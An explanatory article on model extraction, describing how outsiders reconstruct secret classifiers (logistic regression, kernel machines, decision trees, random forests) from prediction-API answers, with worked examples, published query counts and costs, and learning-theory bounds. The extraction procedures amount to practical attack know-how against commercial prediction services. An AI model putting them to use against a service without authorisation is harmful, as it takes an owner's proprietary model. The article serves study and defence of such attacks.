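# Learning a hidden classifier from its decisions: methods, accuracy and the effects of small errors

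## What does it mean to learn a hidden classifier from its decisions?

A classifier is a rule that assigns inputs to classes. A bank's software sorts loan applications into accepted and rejected, a mail program separates spam from other messages, and an image service assigns a category to each photograph. Operators often keep the rule secret, either because it cost money to build or because people who understood it might adjust their applications to suit it. But they still have to release its decisions, and each one reveals a little about the rule. Learning a hidden classifier from its decisions means using them to build a second rule that behaves like the first. Computer scientists study this task mostly under the names model extraction and model stealing. A neighbouring field, strategic classification, studies how people change their behaviour when they learn something about the rule that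 sorts them.

An invented lender illustrates the basic ideas. Each applicant has a credit rating x between 0 and 1, and the ratings are spread evenly over that range, so a tenth of applicants fall between 0.2 and 0.3. The lender accepts everyone whose x is at least 0.6, rejects everyone else, and keeps this threshold secret.

The lender's rule is the hidden classifier, written f, and the lender is its owner. A feature is a fact about the applicant that the rule uses, and this rule's only feature is x. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. Here it is the single point 0.6. With two features it would be a line or a curve, and with hundreds it would be a surface in too many dimensions to draw. An outsider is anyone who learns about f only from its outputs. The outsider's estimate of f is the copy, written f̂, also called a surrogate, a substitute or an extracted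 model.

Suppose an outsider arrives at a copy that accepts from 0.58 upwards. Then f and f̂ treat applicants between 0.58 and 0.6 differently and everyone else alike. That narrow strip is the disagreement region. The disagreement rate ε is the probability that an input lands in it:

ε = Pr[f(x) ≠ f̂(x)], with x drawn from a stated distribution D.

For evenly spread ratings, ε is 0.02.

### What the outsider gets to see

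The label is the decision, accept or reject. Many classifiers produce it by first computing a number called the score, often a probability, and comparing it with a threshold. (In everyday speech x would be called a credit score, but here x is the classifier's input and the score is a number it computes from x.) Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's probability of repaying as 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.6))) and accepts when it is at least one half, that is, when x is at least 0.6. Applicants at 0.1 and 0.58 are both rejected, but their scores are about 0.7% and 45%, so anyone who sees the scores can tell that the second applicant came much closer to being accepted.

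Some owners reveal much more of a classifier's output than others. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the prediction services then sold by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, all of which returned high-precision scores along with the labels. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities.

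The other main difference is whether the outsider chooses the inputs. A query is an input that someone submits to the classifier to see its answer. An outsider who can make queries can invent an applicant at 0.5, then one at 0.75, using each answer to choose the next input. This is a great advantage when the rule is as simple as the lender's. Learning theorists call this a membership query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, illustrates it with poker, where the unknown rule is which of two hands beats the other. The learner picks two hands and asks whether the first one wins. Angluin contrasts this with an equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule ("the first hand has two or three cards of equal value") and receives either a yes or a pair of hands for which the rule fails. No lender answers equivalence queries, but Angluin shows that a learner can instead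 check the proposed rule against randomly drawn cases, though the learner then can't be certain that the rule is correct.

An outsider who can choose queries freely may still not control the features directly. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the outsider fills in the features, from indirect ones, in which the outsider submits raw material and the owner converts it into features by a process that may itself be secret. A real applicant sends payslips and bank statements, and the lender works out x, so an outsider can't easily submit an applicant with x at exactly 0.5.

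Many outsiders don't choose the cases they learn from. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models loan applicants who see only the features and outcomes of other people, such as their friends. If friends who scored 0.31 and 0.52 were rejected and friends who scored 0.66 and 0.9 were approved, the lender's threshold is above 0.52 and no higher than 0.66. The applicant can't narrow that range until another friend applies. The paper's theory assumes that the observed cases come from the same distribution as the applicants, which is generous, since people's friends tend to resemble them.

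Both kinds of outsider also need to know what kind of rule they are copying. The reasoning about friends works only if the outsider knows that the rule is a threshold. Otherwise, for all the outsider can tell from a finite list of decisions, the lender might accept everybody above 0.6 except those between 0.7301 and 0.7302. Most work on exact copying therefore assumes that the outsider knows which family f belongs to and picks f̂ from it. Where the documentation of Amazon's service left out such details, Tramèr and colleagues guessed them, built a copy for each guess and compared its answers with the service's.

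### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for a copy. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the true answer, whatever label the hidden classifier gives. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same label as the hidden classifier, mistakes included, so it equals 1 − ε. Functional equivalence is agreement with the hidden classifier on every possible input.

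The lender's example separates accuracy from fidelity once there is a truth for the lender to get wrong. Suppose that everyone rated 0.3 or higher would in fact repay and nobody below 0.3 would. The lender, with its threshold of 0.6, is much too strict. It wrongly rejects the 30% of applicants between 0.3 and 0.6, and its accuracy is 70%. Now compare two copies:

| Rule | Accepts from | Accuracy | Fidelity to the lender |
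|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden classifier f | 0.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Copy A | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |
| Copy B | 0.58 | 72% | 98% |

Copy A would make better lending decisions, but Copy B matches this lender's decisions more closely. With only two classes, f and f̂ give different labels exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, the disagreement rate is at least |a − b| and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on no more than 2% of inputs, so the choice between aiming for accuracy and aiming for fidelity hardly matters when the hidden classifier is nearly perfect. It matters when the hidden classifier makes many mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues call fidelity "extraction accuracy".

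Functional equivalence is stricter than a disagreement rate of zero. A copy that accepts only ratings strictly above 0.6 differs from the lender's rule only at 0.6. The chance of drawing exactly 0.6 from a continuous range is zero, so ε is 0 even though the two rules are not equivalent. Functional equivalence does not require the same internal workings, however. "Accept if 10x is at least 6" is the same classifier as the lender's, written differently. Jagielski and colleagues make the corresponding point about neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In the common type they study, multiplying the weights going into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The owner's actual weights can therefore never be determined from the answers alone, which can only identify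 the set of networks that behave identically.

In learning theory, Angluin distinguishes exact identification from *probably approximately correct* identification. In exact identification, the learner must find the right rule. In the other, it must, with high probability, find a rule whose disagreement with the right one is at most ε. The requirement is only probabilistic because an unlucky sample can mislead any method.

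### No disagreement rate without a distribution

Copy B's 2% disagreement rate assumes that ratings are evenly spread, and a different mix of applicants would change it even if both rules stayed the same. If half of all applicants had ratings evenly spread between 0.55 and 0.65, the rate would be 10%. If the lender advertised only to people rated above 0.7, it would be zero. Functional equivalence is the only aim that doesn't depend on the distribution of applicants, because two rules that agree on every input agree under any distribution.

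Tramèr and colleagues measure how often a copy disagrees with the hidden classifier in two ways. Test error is the disagreement rate on real records like those used to train the hidden classifier. Uniform error is the disagreement rate on inputs drawn at random from everything the classifier could accept, and they found 10,000 such inputs enough for a stable estimate. The two rates can differ widely. One of their targets was a public decision tree (a rule that asks a series of questions, each depending on the last answer) for recognising spam. After 42,324 queries, their copy matched it on 100.00% of the random inputs but only 87.20% of the real emails. This is probably because random values for the tree's 46 features don't resemble real emails, so the random inputs rarely reached the parts of the tree that classify real messages. A refined method, which left some fields blank in its queries,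 raised agreement on real emails to 99.70%. For a tree built on a survey about steak, agreement was higher on real records (92.45%) than on random ones (86.40%).

A neural network copy's measured agreement with the original also depends on the test inputs. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small network that sorts pictures of clothing. The copies matched the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to mislead it, and 60.2% of random noise. The same copies could fairly be described as 93% or 60% faithful, so readers need to know which inputs a percentage refers to. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still leaves this out of its glossary, which defines fidelity as how closely the substitute matches the target without naming a distribution of inputs.

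### The rival, the applicant and the auditor

Which distribution is the right one depends on who wants the copy and why.

A rival wants a substitute that it can use without paying for each prediction. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a user who expects to need more predictions than the copying takes will save money by copying. They cite the minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google set in 2016 on models that its customers offered for hire. The copy needs to be accurate on the inputs that the rival's own customers will send. It is more useful if it corrects some of the original's mistakes, and its behavior on random noise doesn't matter. The rival can usually choose its queries but has to pay for them, so it wants to use few of them.

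An applicant who wants to be accepted has little use for the whole rule. Someone at 0.5 needs to know where the boundary lies just above her and what it would take to reach it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this kind of aim, using the example of email senders facing a filter. The outsider has an ideal input, with a cost for each departure from it, and looks for the lowest-cost input that gets the label it wants. It doesn't need to learn the whole decision boundary, and the definition doesn't involve a distribution of inputs.

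The disagreement rate can be misleading for such a person. Copies with thresholds of 0.58 and 0.62 both have an ε of 0.02. If the applicant at 0.5 trusts the 0.62 copy, she pays off slightly more debt than necessary and gets her loan. If she trusts the 0.58 copy, she pays off nearly as much and is still rejected. When a whole population acts on the 0.58 copy, the damage can far exceed 2%.

An auditor who wants to know how the rule treats different groups of people needs a copy with high fidelity, because the owner's mistakes are what the audit is investigating. The copy also needs high fidelity within each group. Suppose the lender applies its 0.6 threshold to 95% of applicants but quietly rejects everyone from the one district where the other 5% live, though their ratings are spread just as evenly. A copy that uses 0.6 for everybody is wrong only about the district's applicants rated 0.6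 or higher, who make up 40% of that 5%, or 2% of all applicants. The copy has 98% fidelity, the same as Copy B, but an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the lender treats all districts alike.

Auditors also tend to be able to make only a few queries. Ghalme and colleagues describe how OpenSCHUFA, a data-donation platform, collected records from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system. People who volunteer their records may differ from people who don't, so an auditor using such data has to consider whether the sample represents the population before trying to copy the classifier.

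### Origins

In the earliest of this work, Angluin's 1988 learner puts its questions to a helpful source, such as a human expert teaching a program. Lowd and Meek replaced the expert in 2005 with a classifier whose owner would rather not help, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues applied the problem to commercial services, copying models they had set up themselves on Amazon and BigML. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues had by then considered the people being classified, in *Strategic Classification* (2015). They argued that secrecy, which credit scorers and others defend as a protection against gaming, "is not a robust solution to the problem", since information leaks and an outsider can often learn the rule from its outcomes. They made this remark in their introduction without a proof, and allowed that good performance might require secrecy in some cases. Ghalme and colleagues took the remark as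 their starting point six years later. Research on copying models now extends to language models, image generators and self-driving software, according to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, who judge that existing theory cannot yet quantify the limits of what an outsider can extract.

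## How can a simple classifier be recovered from its answers?

The lender described above used one feature and one threshold, but most real classifiers combine several features. The two most common simple designs are the linear classifier and the decision tree. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree asks a series of questions, each about a single feature. Outsiders can recover both kinds exactly or almost exactly. The number of queries they need depends mainly on whether the owner returns scores or only labels.

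### Linear classifiers with scores

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that returns a probability as its score. Every prediction service that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 supported it. For an input with d features, the model has d weights w₁, …, w_d and a constant β. It computes the total

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

and converts this total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

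As before, the label is "accept" when p is at least one half, which happens when s is at least zero. The decision boundary is therefore the set of inputs where s = 0, which is a straight line for two features and a plane for three.

An outsider who submits x and receives p can compute the score s = ln(p/(1 − p)), also called the log-odds. The only unknowns left in the first formula are then the weights and β, which are never squared or multiplied together, so each score gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. With fewer than d + 1 equations, infinitely many combinations of weights and β fit the answers. With d + 1 equations there is exactly one solution, as long as none of them follows from the others. For two features, this condition means that the three queried points must not lie on one line, and randomly chosen points almost never do. The outsider can therefore choose all the inputs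 in advance and submit them in one batch.

Take a lender with two features whose hidden weights are w = (2, −1), with β = −0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | β = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | w₁ + β = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

Subtracting β gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, which completes the model. These values use log-odds computed from the unrounded scores. An outsider with only the three-digit scores in the table would get w₁ = 2.001 and w₂ = −1.005.

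Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression model for each of their two-class datasets. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every real record and random input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The cost of copying depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner used for training. A service that hopes to recover a large training bill through small prediction fees is therefore very vulnerable to this attack.

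With more than two classes, the model has a set of weights for each class, and each query returns a score for each class. Every score now depends on all the weights, so the equations are no longer linear. The outsider solves them by starting from a guess and adjusting it until the predicted scores match the returned ones. For the multiclass version of logistic regression, a small penalty on large weights ensures that this search has only one solution. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class model with 530 unknowns perfectly using 530 queries, and even 265 queries gave 99.96% agreement on real records. A small neural network is harder to copy because the search can settle on a wrong solution. One with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to reach the same 99.96% agreement.

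Guessing the wrong kind of model also makes recovery harder. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the 530-parameter model as if it were a neural network, they used a copy with 111,005 parameters and ten times as many queries, and its labels still matched the original's on only 99.5% of inputs.

Commercial services add a complication, because they transform the data before the model sees it. Amazon's service by default turned each category into a group of zero-or-one features. It also cut the range of each numerical input into bins, with a zero-or-one feature for each bin. To find the edges of the bins, the outsider moves one number along its range and notes where the score jumps. Amazon's handling of incomplete inputs then made the algebra easy. If a user left a field blank, the service set all the corresponding features to zero, so the outsider could fill in one field at a time and solve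 for its weights separately. These are the 2016 results on Amazon:

| Model | Transformation | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (2 classes) | bins | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Digits (10 classes) | none | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Iris (3 classes) | bins | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (2 classes) | categories and bins | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The digits model has 64 features and ten classes, so it has 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, the same as the number of queries. The circles data has only two input fields, so most of its 278 queries must have been used to find bin edges.

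After these results, services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft still returned scores for regression and classification models, according to *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019).

### Linear classifiers with labels only

Suppose the two-feature lender stops returning scores, and the outsider learns only that (0, 0) is rejected and (1, 0) is accepted. The boundary must cross the x₁ axis between these points. The outsider can find the crossing by bisection, testing the midpoint of the interval and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. The lender accepts (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0) but rejects (0.125, 0), (0.1875, 0) and every other point on the axis below 0.25, so the interval closes in on 0.25. Each query halves the interval, and ten queries make it narrower than 0.001.

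The same procedure works on the other axis, provided that x₂ can be negative. The lender accepts (0, −1) and rejects (0, 0), and bisection between them converges to x₂ = −0.5. Finding both crossings took 23 queries. The only straight line through (0.25, 0) and (0, −0.5) is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 = 0, which is the lender's boundary. Since the lender rejects (0, 0), the outsider also knows which side of the line the lender accepts.

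The outsider can now predict the label of every input except those extremely close to the line, but can't predict the scores. A lender with w = (20, −10) and β = −5 gives the same labels as the original lender everywhere, but its score at (1, 0) is 0.9999997, while the original's is 0.818. Multiplying all the weights and β by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the outsider can't work out that number from labels alone. A single score from any point off the boundary would determine it.

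Searching along the axes can't reach the crossing at −0.5 if the owner doesn't allow negative values of x₂. The method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005 can start from any boundary point. It works as follows on the same lender.

1. Take one accepted and one rejected input, and change the rejected one into the accepted one feature by feature until the label flips. The outsider now has two inputs that differ in a single feature and have different labels. Here they are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the feature is x₁.
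2. Bisect along that feature to reach the boundary at (0.25, 0).
3. Step one unit back along the same feature, to (−0.75, 0), and then search along another feature for the point where the label flips again. This happens at x₂ = −2. Two units of x₂ make up for one unit of x₁, so the weight of x₂ is half as large. It is negative, because x₂ had to go down to bring the total up.
4. Repeat the third step for every remaining feature.

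If the weight of x₁ is set to 1, the weights are (1, −0.5), and the boundary point gives β = −0.25. These are the lender's numbers divided by 2. A feature with a tiny weight takes longer to measure, because the outsider must change it a lot before the label flips. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore give a query count for this method that rises as the smallest weight shrinks.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the Lowd–Meek attack needed an average of about 2,050 queries, and at most 5,650, to work well on their logistic regressions. That is 50 times as many as the same models needed when they returned scores. The method works only for two classes. It also fails when the owner converts raw inputs into features, because the outsider can't vary one feature freely.

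### Letting the copy choose the queries

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a more flexible approach, which they call adaptive retraining. The outsider doesn't calculate the weights but trains a copy on labelled examples, as the owner trained the original, and concentrates on choosing good examples. With a budget of, say, 1,000 queries and ten rounds, the outsider does the following:

1. Submit 100 random inputs and train a copy on the labels.
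2. Find 100 new inputs that lie along the copy's own decision boundary, where the copy is least certain.
3. Submit them, add the answers to the collection and train the copy again.
4. Return to the second step until the budget runs out.

The choice of inputs matters because the outsider would learn nothing new from most labels. Suppose the boundary in the first copy of the two-feature lender crosses the x₁ axis at 0.35, when the lender's boundary crosses it at 0.25. Both accept (5, 0), so querying that point would not improve the copy. But the copy rejects (0.3, 0) and the lender accepts it, so the outsider would have to move the copy's boundary to match that answer.

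On the linear models, adaptive retraining reached more than 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries. It did better than Lowd–Meek with small budgets, but Lowd–Meek was clearly more efficient once the budget was large enough to search along every feature. Adaptive retraining also beat two simpler ways of choosing training examples: random inputs and line searches for points near the true boundary. It worked about as well when the owner converted categories into features in a hidden step.

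With more than two classes, adaptive retraining was again the best of the three methods. It passed 99.9% agreement with 100 queries per unknown, or 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the digits model. Copies made from scores were similar or better with a hundredth as many queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this problem was already familiar in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They borrowed an algorithm from that field for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The algorithm keeps track of all the weight vectors consistent with the answers so far, and constructs each new input to quickly rule out as many of them as it can. They measure its success by geometric error, which is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after both are scaled to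 length 1.

For a model of handwritten digits with 64 features, 900 queries reduced the geometric error to 0.0001 or less and cost $0.09 at Amazon's list prices. With an error of 0.0001, the copy's boundary is tilted about 0.006 degrees from the true one. Across the datasets tested, making the error exponentially smaller multiplied the number of queries by only about 1.3 to 1.5.

The older Lowd–Meek attack did much worse by this measure. On a breast cancer dataset, the active-learning algorithm reached an error below 0.0001 with 400 queries. Lowd–Meek used 940 or 970 (the paper gives both figures) and ended with an error of 0.162, a tilt of about 9 degrees. On the digits, it used 1,879 queries and ended with an error of 0.665, or about 39 degrees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that Lowd and Meek didn't design their method to minimise geometric error. The number of queries may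 also explain part of the gap, since Lowd–Meek used about 29 for each unknown on the digits, while Tramèr and colleagues had used 50.

Geometric error also differs from what most outsiders care about. It measures how far the boundary has tilted, whereas the disagreement rate depends on how many people fall between the original and recovered boundaries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that geometric error often has no direct correlation with the usual measures of model quality.

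### Curved boundaries

A kernel classifier can have a curved boundary. It compares each input with stored training examples and adds up the weighted similarities. The most common kind is the support vector machine, which uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

Some of these classifiers become linear when their inputs are described by different features. Suppose the boundary is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. If the outsider treats x₁² and x₂² as the features, the same boundary is a straight line. A similar change of features works for any polynomial kernel, and Tramèr and colleagues observe that the Lowd–Meek attack then applies to the enlarged list of features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Lowd–Meek changes one feature at a time, but if the list contains both x₁ and x₁², setting x₁ to 2 forces x₁² to be 4, so the attack may need an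 input that cannot exist.

The popular radial-basis kernel, in which similarity fades with distance, corresponds to an infinite list of features, so this approach doesn't work for it. Outsiders have to train a copy on the classifier's answers instead. In 2016, adaptive retraining with about 2,050 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals over 99% of the time, after the outsider had tried several values of the setting that controls how fast similarity fades.

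Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed the selection step. For each new example, they draw a set of random inputs, run them through the local copy, submit only the one closest to the copy's boundary, and retrain. This took 1,001 queries instead of 11,301 on a dataset about mushrooms, and 48 instead of 10,901 on the Adult income data. Across four datasets, the number of queries fell by a factor of between about 5 and more than 200. However, test accuracy also fell on three of the four, from 98.5% to 94.5% for the mushrooms, so some of the reduction came from accepting a worse copy. The figure of 48 also looks misleadingly low, because so few labels can't determine a complicated boundary. The Adult classifier probably gives the same label to almost every input.

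Kernel classifiers that return scores can also reveal their stored examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a kernel version of logistic regression that compared each input with 20 stored images of handwritten digits. They treated the pixels of these images and the model's weights as unknowns, and solved 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns. The solution contained recognisable likenesses of the training images.

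### Decision trees with scores

Solving equations doesn't work on a decision tree. A tree divides the inputs into boxes, one for each endpoint, or leaf, and gives every input in a box the same label and score. Small changes in the input usually don't change either, so there is no slope from which to calculate a weight.

Tramèr and colleagues used the score differently, to tell the leaves of a decision tree apart. BigML, which specialised in trees, returned a confidence value to five decimal places with each label. Two leaves seldom have the same label and the same confidence, so the pair usually identifies the leaf. The researchers' path-finding algorithm uses these pairs to map the tree.

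An invented lender uses a decision tree with two features. One is the applicant's rating, from 0 to 1, and the other is housing, which can be "owner", "renter" or "with family". The outsider knows these features and their possible values. The tree rejects everyone rated 0.4 or below, with confidence 0.91. Among applicants rated above 0.4, it accepts home owners with confidence 0.88, rejects non-owners rated 0.7 or below with confidence 0.64, and accepts non-owners rated above 0.7 with confidence 0.79.

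The outsider starts with a renter rated 0.5 and receives "reject, 0.64". They then vary the rating and keep housing fixed. A renter rated 0 gets "reject, 0.91" and one rated 1 gets "accept, 0.79", so the first leaf ends on each side of 0.5. Bisection finds the edges at 0.4 and 0.7. The outsider then returns to 0.5 and tries the other kinds of housing. Someone living with family also gets "reject, 0.64", while an owner gets "accept, 0.88". The first leaf therefore covers non-owners rated above 0.4 and up to 0.7.

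The search also finds three new leaves, and the outsider repeats the procedure from one input in each. The map is complete when no search returns a new leaf name. The outsider could not have found the edge at 0.4 among renters from labels alone, because the lender rejects renters on both sides of it.

The outsider can mistake two leaves for one if they share a name. If they lie next to each other along a search, the outsider sees no change and misses the edge between them. The algorithm partly guards against this confusion by checking each familiar name against the conditions already recorded for it. If the name turns up where those conditions don't hold, the outsider treats the leaf as new.

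BigML also accepted incomplete inputs, which considerably reduced the number of queries the attack needed. When a tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the label and confidence at that point. The outsider can therefore begin with a blank input, which stops at the first test, and then fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature used in the first test moves the input further down the tree. BigML's answers even listed the features involved, which identified the next one directly. The outsider can then uncover the tree layer by layer from the top, without rediscovering the same tests from many different leaves.

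Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. They ran the trees locally and returned only what a paying customer would have seen.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct names | Queries, complete inputs | Queries, incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 |
| GSS (social survey) | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 2,752 |
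| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 4,081 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 21,808 |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Medical cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 1,788 |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |

Both versions recovered the tree perfectly whenever every leaf had its own name. All eight copies made with incomplete inputs agreed with the originals on at least 99.6% of both real and random inputs. The version using incomplete inputs took more queries than the other only for the steak tree, because the other version missed many of the leaves and stopped early.

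They then repeated the German credit attack on BigML's live service, setting up the tree as a private model in one account and attacking it from another. The 1,150 queries took 631 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for replies. The copy matched the tree exactly.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that by 2019 Google and Microsoft identified the exact leaf that an input reached, which is all the basic algorithm needs. They found that support for incomplete inputs was less common.

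### Decision trees with labels only

Tramèr and colleagues didn't test trees that return only labels, and they doubted that retraining would work on them. The usual training methods build a tree by choosing the best test at each point without looking ahead, so a small change in the examples can lead to a different tree.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did test it, using another active learning method. The outsider generates random inputs and, for each one in turn, compares the current tree with an altered version that labels the input differently. If the altered version fits the earlier answers almost as well, the label is uncertain and the outsider submits the input. Otherwise the outsider submits it with a smaller probability, and gives these answers extra weight in training to make up for the skipped inputs.

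Without leaf names, extraction took 244,188 queries on the Adult data and 254,892 on the GSS survey, about 13 times the 18,323 and 18,907 that path-finding needed. On the steak survey it took fewer queries than path-finding (1,334 against 5,205), but the copy had low fidelity. The original tree predicted people's preferences correctly 52.1% of the time and the copy 73.1%. If both figures come from the same test records, the two trees must disagree on at least 21% of them.

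Exact recovery from labels is possible in principle. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method for an outsider who knows the features and the depth of the tree. A single logical formula represents every tree with those features and that depth. Each answer adds a condition to the formula, which eliminates all the trees that would have given a different answer. Once all the remaining trees give the same answer for every input, the outsider can stop, knowing that the copy is right, whereas retraining gives no such signal. Because the number of candidate trees is enormous, the method uses approximate counting to avoid listing them.

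### Worst-case guarantees for trees and forests

Path-finding is guaranteed to recover the tree if every leaf has a distinct name and no box is narrower than the precision of the search. At worst, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves, because the outsider may have to find the same edges again from each leaf. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this repetition on trees that run inside the protected areas of a processor. The attacker can observe from hardware traces which way the program branches at each test, so it needs only one search per test, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of leaves. This attacker is not an outsider in the usual sense, because it has more information than the classifier's answers.

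A random forest is a collection of trees that vote on each input. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that outsiders could make only coarse copies of forests, though they didn't attack any. Path-finding can't be used on a forest because an input reaches a different leaf in every tree. But a forest's decisions divide the inputs into boxes with edges parallel to the axes, so a single tree can reproduce them exactly if it is large enough.

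Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use this fact in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* to recover forests exactly. For any input and any region, the owner gives the outsider the input's label and the nearest input in that region with a different label, or reports that there is none. This nearest input is called an optimal counterfactual explanation. A lender might provide something similar when it tells a rejected applicant what would have had to be different.

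The procedure begins with the whole space of inputs as one box. The outsider submits the centre of the box and asks for the nearest input with a different label. Suppose the box is the unit square, so its centre is (0.5, 0.5), and the answer is (0.5, 0.4). Only x₂ has changed, so there is an edge at x₂ = 0.4, and the outsider cuts the box in two there. The outsider then repeats the step in each part. A box is finished when the owner reports that it contains no input with a different label. Once every box is finished, the outsider knows that the copy is functionally equivalent to the original.

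Khouna and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of distinct edges on each feature. This happens when the classifier's decisions form a chessboard pattern, because each square has to be checked separately. With ten features and three edges on each, there are 4¹⁰ boxes, about a million, and the procedure can take about 2.1 million queries.

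Khouna and colleagues compare this with the number of queries that someone who already knew the tree would need to confirm it, which is only 61 for the most favourable tree with the same edges. The ratio between the two numbers is the procedure's competitive ratio, and they prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space in this way can guarantee a better one. The procedure therefore guarantees an exact copy, but not that copying will take few queries.

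In practice, recovery took far fewer queries than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues trained forests of 5 to 100 trees on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, and recovered every one exactly with between 74 and 148 queries on average. A forest with about 9,150 nodes needed only twice as many queries as one with 487. Large forests contain a lot of repetition, and the function they compute can be much simpler than you would expect from their size. But COMPAS is an easy dataset, because it has only five features, three of them binary, which leaves little room for a chessboard pattern.

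On single trees from five datasets, the procedure usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. Its advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features, as the worst-case formula would suggest. Comparing query counts favours the newer method, because each of its answers contains much more information than the name of a leaf and requires solving an optimisation problem. The proof requires every answer to be the nearest counterfactual. If an owner returned one that was merely close, the outsider could cut a box in the wrong place and would lose the guarantee.

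## How many answers does a given accuracy take?

The attacks described so far took from a few dozen queries to more than 250,000. Learning theory can explain part of this range by showing how fast the number of answers must grow as the disagreement rate shrinks. The growth depends mostly on whether the outsider can choose the inputs. The lender with one rating and a secret threshold of 0.6 illustrates the difference.

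### Finding a threshold

Suppose an outsider sees the lender's decisions on n random applicants and knows that the rule is a threshold. The threshold must lie between the highest rejected rating and the lowest accepted one, so the outsider guesses the midpoint. Because ratings are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, the disagreement rate equals the distance between the guess and the true threshold, 0.6.

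With n random ratings, the nearest ones above and below 0.6 are each about 1/n away on average, so the gap between them is about 2/n wide on average. Since 0.6 is equally likely to fall anywhere in this gap, its expected distance from the middle is a quarter of the gap's average width, or about 1/(2n). With 100 decisions, the expected disagreement rate is therefore about 0.005.

An outsider who chooses the ratings can use the bisection procedure from the last section. After k queries, the threshold lies in an interval of width 1/2^k, so guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half that width. Seven queries guarantee an error of at most 1/256, or 0.0039. For this lender, they narrow the interval to between 0.594 and 0.602, which gives a guess of 0.598.

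The advantage of queries over random decisions grows quickly as the target error shrinks. Reaching an expected error of 0.0005 takes 1,000 random decisions, while 10 queries guarantee an error that small. For 0.0000005, it takes a million random decisions or 20 queries. *Interactive Machine Learning (2025)* calls this an exponential speedup.

Decisions on random applicants are inefficient because the outsider could have predicted most of them. Once the gap has narrowed to 0.02, only one new applicant in 50 has a rating inside it, and the other 49 decisions add no information. The wait for a useful decision grows as the gap narrows, whereas an outsider who chooses the queries can always place the next one in the middle of the gap.

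An unlucky sample of decisions can give an error well above the average. The chance that the error from n random decisions exceeds x is about e^(−2nx), so with 100 decisions the error is above 0.015 about one time in twenty. An outsider who wants to be 95% sure of an error below 0.005 needs about 300 decisions.

### The general rates

Probably approximately correct learning makes this a general requirement. The outsider picks a disagreement rate ε and a failure probability δ, and the method must keep disagreement with the hidden rule within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every rule in the family and every distribution of inputs. In the example above, ε was 0.005 and δ was 0.05.

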